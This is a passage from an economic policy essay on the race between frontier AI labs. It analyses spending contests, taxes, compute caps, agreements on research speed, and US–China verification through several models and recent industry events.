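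Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that some technological leads last. Leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted decades because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI might also improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes permanent, though Arbel and Tokson doubt this because hardware and electricity would still limit progress. The blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* likewise treats very rapid self-improvement as the main exception to the pattern of leads not lasting. Nobody won lasting dominance from electricity, cars or computers, but if AI improved itself that quickly, a country six months behind could fall hopelessly behind overnight. The essay adds that nobody would then have time to correct a dangerous system, so the winner would probably lose control of it too.

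Labs may therefore be making a mistake by hurrying, even from a selfish point of view. In the three-lab example, when both rivals spend $200 billion, a lab's second $100 billion adds only $20 billion to its expected profit. If the extra spending also added more than about 7 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroyed the whole prize, the lab would do better to hold back, even with both rivals still racing. A lab that thinks it is much safer than its rivals could reach the opposite conclusion if winning would stop them from building something worse.

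### What a national lead is worth

Anthropic accepts that rank matters and argues that the United States should try to stay 12 to 24 months ahead of China. Like the Carnegie Endowment, it worries about repression and military dominance by authoritarian states. It adds that AI would reduce these states' need for human enforcers, and that armed forces could put a new AI capability into use within weeks. In Anthropic's view, a comfortable lead would give democracies time to set rules and would ease the competitive pressure to cut back on safety. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict.

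Anthropic agrees with Arbel and Tokson that the AI race has no finish line, but they differ over whether a lead can last. Anthropic estimates that American labs lead Chinese ones by at least several months, and thinks better enforcement of chip export controls would extend that lead. It also wants to stop Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Both measures would hold China back without requiring American labs to spend more. However, Anthropic attributes the lead mainly to computing power, so a spending cut that applied only to American labs would probably shrink it.

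Distillation also complicates the case for spillovers. Anthropic says distillation lets Chinese labs "free-ride" on billions of dollars of American investment. Bloom and colleagues count such free-riding as a benefit, because other firms get useful knowledge cheaply. Anthropic counts it as a loss because of who gets the knowledge and what they might do with it.

### A break-even test

We can put these arguments into one calculation. Suppose a common rule makes the three labs in the example cut their spending from $200 billion to $100 billion each. Their chances of winning stay the same, and together they save $300 billion. Let b be the benefit, in dollars, that outsiders would have received from each dollar cut, after subtracting any harm. If 40 per cent of the spending is a transfer, the effects are:

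| Group | Effect of the cut ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| The three labs | +300 |
| Chip makers and researchers who receive the transfers | −120 |
| Outsiders | −300 × b |
| Society as a whole | 180 − 300 × b |

The cut helps society only if b is below 60 cents. In general, the threshold is one dollar minus the share that is a transfer, so with no transfers it would be a dollar. The labs would welcome the cut whatever b was. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* similarly argues that the speed that suits all the labs together need not be best for society, because they ignore the gains to consumers and the losses to outsiders.

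Estimates from ordinary companies suggest that b could easily exceed 60 cents. The figures from Lucking and colleagues imply that a dollar of research adds about 54 cents a year to other firms' output. If half of the money cut would have gone to research, and the rest would have done nothing for outsiders, then outsiders would lose 27 cents a year for each dollar cut, and their total loss would pass 60 cents in a little over two years.

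However, AI knowledge may not stay valuable that long, and rival labs often work on the same problems, which economists call "stepping on toes". If another lab would have made the same discovery soon afterwards, the spending cut only delays the benefit. A one-year delay to the $37 billion improvement that American users reported between 2025 and 2026 would cost them about 12 cents per dollar cut. That is well below the threshold, though businesses and people in other countries would also lose something.

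The risk of disaster could outweigh all of this. If the extra $300 billion raised the chance of a catastrophe costing $180 trillion by one in a thousand, the expected harm would be $180 billion, or 60 cents per extra dollar spent. Nobody knows that probability, and nobody appears to have measured b for a frontier lab. The evidence suggests that research others can learn from has usually been worth far more than it cost, so cutting it needs a strong justification, such as a serious danger. It is easier to defend cutting duplicate projects, or data centres that a company builds mainly to keep up with rivals.

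## What taxes, caps and agreements would do

Frank's progressive consumption tax would do little to slow spending on data centres, because it exempts whatever a household saves, including money put into AI companies' shares. Frank expects high earners to save more under his tax, which could even make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money.

The principle behind the tax is to charge for the activity that lowers rivals' rank. Applied to AI, that would mean taxing labs' spending on compute, researchers and stronger models. Frank does not appear to have proposed such a tax, and the economists who want to tax AI mostly have other aims.

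### A tax and a cap in the three-lab contest

Take the three labs competing for a $900 billion prize, and suppose the government charges a dollar of tax on every dollar they spend. In billions of dollars,

expected profit = 900 × (own spending ÷ total spending) − 2 × own spending.

A lab will now spend an extra dollar only if that raises its expected winnings by at least two dollars, so each lab spends $100 billion instead of $200 billion. A cap of $100 billion per lab would cut spending by the same amount.

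| | No rule | 100% tax | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per lab ($ billion) | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Tax per lab ($ billion) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Each lab's chance of winning | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Expected profit per lab ($ billion) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Public revenue ($ billion) | 0 | 300 | 0 |

The tax leaves the labs no worse off than the race did. Each lab still pays $200 billion, but half of it now goes to the government. Under the cap, the labs keep that half, so they should prefer a cap to a tax. Neither remedy is worthwhile if the cut in spending costs outsiders more than the 60 cents per dollar in the break-even test.

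A tax and a cap differ more when the labs are unequal. Suppose one lab spends $300 billion and two others spend $150 billion each, which gives the leader a 50 per cent chance of winning. A 100 per cent tax would halve everyone's spending and preserve those chances, much as if Frank's bulls all had antlers half the size. A cap of $100 billion per lab would cut the leader's chance to 33 per cent, so the leader would fight it. Capping each lab at half its past spending would keep the ranking, but labs that expected the rule would have a reason to spend more beforehand.

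A cap also needs penalties, because a lab that secretly broke it while the others complied could still gain about $51 billion. If inspectors caught such cheating half the time, the fine would have to exceed about $100 billion to deter it.

### Compute taxes and token taxes

A compute tax applies to the computing power used for AI, while a token tax applies to a model's output, measured in tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies bill for use. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider both as ways to replace the revenue governments would lose if AI took over human work. They explicitly leave aside taxes meant to correct harms.

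They prefer token taxes for raising revenue. A token tax on final consumers works like a sales tax and doesn't affect investment decisions. A compute tax discourages investment, because chips are capital, like factory machines. They would reserve a compute tax mainly for a distant future in which autonomous AI systems own much of the economy's capital.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, explain how a token tax could work. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The company that supplies the computing power would check the token counts, because AI companies can misreport them. The tax would go to the country where people use the model, so countries without their own AI industry would also collect revenue. Irwin and colleagues want the tax to protect public finances and living standards, limit global inequality,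 and keep governments dependent on their citizens. They would exempt business customers to avoid discouraging investment in AI.

A tax meant to slow a positional arms race would need almost the opposite design from Korinek and Lockwood's token tax. They see reduced investment as a drawback of a compute tax, but for a tax on the arms race it would be the purpose. Their token tax would fall on someone using a chatbot to understand a lease, which doesn't lower anyone else's rank, but not on a lab training its next model.

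Taxing exceptional profits wouldn't slow the race either. Korinek and Lockwood like such taxes because a company that can deduct all its investment has no reason to change how much it invests. In the three-lab contest, a 50 per cent profit tax with all spending deductible would halve both what a lab gains from spending an extra dollar and what that dollar costs it, so each lab would still spend $200 billion.

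Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to Frank because they consider taxes that correct harms. The possible harms they list include higher electricity bills, lost jobs and catastrophic risk, but not the losses that labs inflict on each other. They argue that when harm arises during production and can't be undone, a tax should fall close to the source of the harm. That favours taxing the compute used to develop models over taxing tokens. The rate would be hard to choose because the expected cost of a catastrophe is speculative.

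Faivre and Cen also see a political advantage in taxes, because the US Congress can pass them by a simple majority, while most other laws need a larger one to overcome a filibuster. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Electricity use is easy to measure, but such a tax charges the same for a kilowatt-hour used to train a new model as for one used to answer a customer's question.

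The strongest objection to all these taxes is that they would slow growth. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, Muresianu compares AI taxes to a nineteenth-century tax designed to slow down railways. He attributes part of Europe's and Japan's economic lag to slow adoption of new technology. This is a good argument against taxing the use of AI, but a weaker one against taxing research compute, which would leave labs with more chips for serving customers, although those customers would wait longer for better models.

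Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that some advocates of AI taxes want to slow the industry so that society has time to adjust, but warn that higher taxes on capital reduce investment and growth, and do so more when other countries don't join in, because capital can move. In the three-lab contest, if the 100 per cent tax misses one lab, the two taxed labs cut their spending to $72 billion each. The untaxed lab raises its own to $216 billion, and its chance of winning rises from 33 to 60 per cent.

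### A common rule on speed

A rule could instead limit the share of compute that labs devote to making models more capable. The economist Li Gan models this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* for a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Faster progress improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but gives safety researchers less time, and a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab.

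Gan compares how much safety a month of delay must buy before a lab will accept it. The model adds up the risk of catastrophe month by month, and the smallest reduction in that running total that justifies another month's delay is

for a racing lab: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 per cent

under a common rule: r = 0.25 per cent.

N is the number of labs, here three, and r is the monthly rate at which labs discount future profits. A racing lab multiplies r by three because it counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second term is the incentive to win the contest, which depends on κ, how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π, the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. This term disappears under a common rule because the labs all arrive together and none gains a head start.

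| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common-rule share alone | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | – | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

If one lab holds back alone, risk falls by only about 27 per cent as much as it does under the common rule. The common rule nearly ends capability research, and AI still advances only because of the model's assumption that the labs' compute doubles every six months. The rule maximises the labs' joint profits, ignoring what customers lose by waiting an extra four years and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

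The numbers are for a scenario in which the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then set κ to a value that would make them choose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, but not whether competition is that strong. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8 per cent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the labs race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, though Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

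### Why labs need to see each other stop

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research and sticks to it, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, two firms watch each other and decide when to stop for good. Each step forward raises a firm's future profits by some percentage and carries some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. As long as the percentage gain exceeds the risk, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. For example, if another step would raise profits by 5 per cent at a 2 per cent risk of disaster, no agreement to stop would hold.

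Once the risk exceeds the gain, each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too. If the firms can observe each other perfectly, both will stop, because each knows that its rival would notice it stopping and, now alone in the race, would also find the next step too dangerous. One firm can therefore end the race in this model by stopping, whereas the rivals in Gan's model only slow down.

That result depends on each firm quickly detecting that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that if detection is too slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes, each continuing because it expects the other to. With faster detection, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, and they race further than they should while they wait.

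Whether firms stop racing also depends on trust. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a fanatic that will never stop, both race to disaster even when neither is a fanatic. At middling levels of trust, they may stop at once or never. Better monitoring can then make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

### The White House accord and Anthropic's delay

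The US industry's main agreement so far does not limit how fast companies develop AI. On 29 September 2026, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord contains no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

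Audits could still make the race somewhat safer by pushing labs to do more safety work, but labs may respond by racing harder. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety research rises from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the labs take compute from customers to raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent when the same safety effort is combined with a common rule on speed. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so it does little to give rivals the view of each other that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need.

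Two months later, Anthropic unilaterally slowed one part of its work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown in September, had revealed a delay at his own company. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it from theft. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

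The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect on danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both assessments may be right, since a company can lose customers over a six-week delay without much change in when the industry reaches a dangerous level.

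Amodei also committed Anthropic to an experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the next one. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days initially. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A legal waiting period would be a common rule in Frank's sense, but it is narrower than a cap because labs could sell a new model while they waited.

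*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a reason to think that restraint by one company achieves more than these estimates suggest. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, labs compete for rank in responsibility as well as in capability. However, this is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and he offers no measurements. This competition also seems more likely to spread practices that are easy to adopt than ones that would make a lab lose its lead.

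### When rivalry moves to algorithms

A limit on one kind of spending may lead rivals to spend more on another. Labs that can't add research compute can still look for better algorithms, which get more out of the chips they have. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic and other companies have used their models for years to make their chips' calculations more efficient. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not limit this work.

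A cap on all of a lab's research compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Lifland favours caps of this kind. But the cap would have to be tight to have much effect. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute that goes to research lengthens an 18-month takeoff to only about 22 months.

If a cap stopped labs from buying more research compute, they would probably bid more for researchers. Much of that money would be a transfer to the researchers, so it would waste less than spending on duplicate data centres. But a cap meant to make AI safer would achieve less if the best-paid researchers found ways around it. A tax on all of a lab's development spending, including salaries, would remove the incentive to shift spending from compute to researchers, but governments would have to distinguish AI development from ordinary software work,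 and companies would have a strong incentive to blur the distinction.

### Competition law

Rivals who agree to spend less on competing look much like a cartel. The three labs in the example would welcome a joint cut even if customers lost more than the labs gained, so competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious.

Antitrust law leaves some room for agreements between labs. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research joint ventures and standard-setting fall under the "rule of reason", so courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He thinks his results support treating a limit on the pace of research differently from an agreement on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The law firm Crowell & Moring has already raised antitrust concerns about the White House accord, which only has companies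 meet regularly to set safety standards. A government tax or limit would avoid most of this difficulty, because the labs would not be making an agreement with each other.

Competition policy could also work against a slowdown by encouraging new rivals. In Gan's model, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months with two labs and carries a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe, while with four labs it lasts under 15 months and the risk is 81 per cent. This result doesn't make a case for mergers, because they would leave customers with fewer companies to choose from and the model leaves out prices.

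### Verification between the United States and China

A US rule on its own could slow American labs only until Chinese labs caught up. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, whereas Gan's common rule adds 51 months to the takeoff period. If the United States could delay for only 12 months, the risk in Gan's scenario would still be 47 per cent.

Lifland similarly thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and so probably a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race anyway. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would slow down at home, seek coordination with China on safety and keep the export controls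 on chips.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest their model could also describe the United States and China. If so, Lifland's pause would work only if China could see it and believed the United States would keep to it, and if the US government also thought China might stop. Scott Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't suggests very little trust on the American side. The White House has agreed with China on an incident hotline, which may help the two governments talk, but neither would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.

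Inspectors could verify data centres much more easily than algorithms. Large sites use a lot of electricity, and Irwin and colleagues point out that cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it is for training or running models. A government could require these records from companies in its own country. Rival states would have to let each other's inspectors check the records, and neither side could be sure it had seen every site. No court could fine a country that cheated, so the main penalty would be that the other side started racing again. This would deter cheating only if the other side found out in time to catch up.
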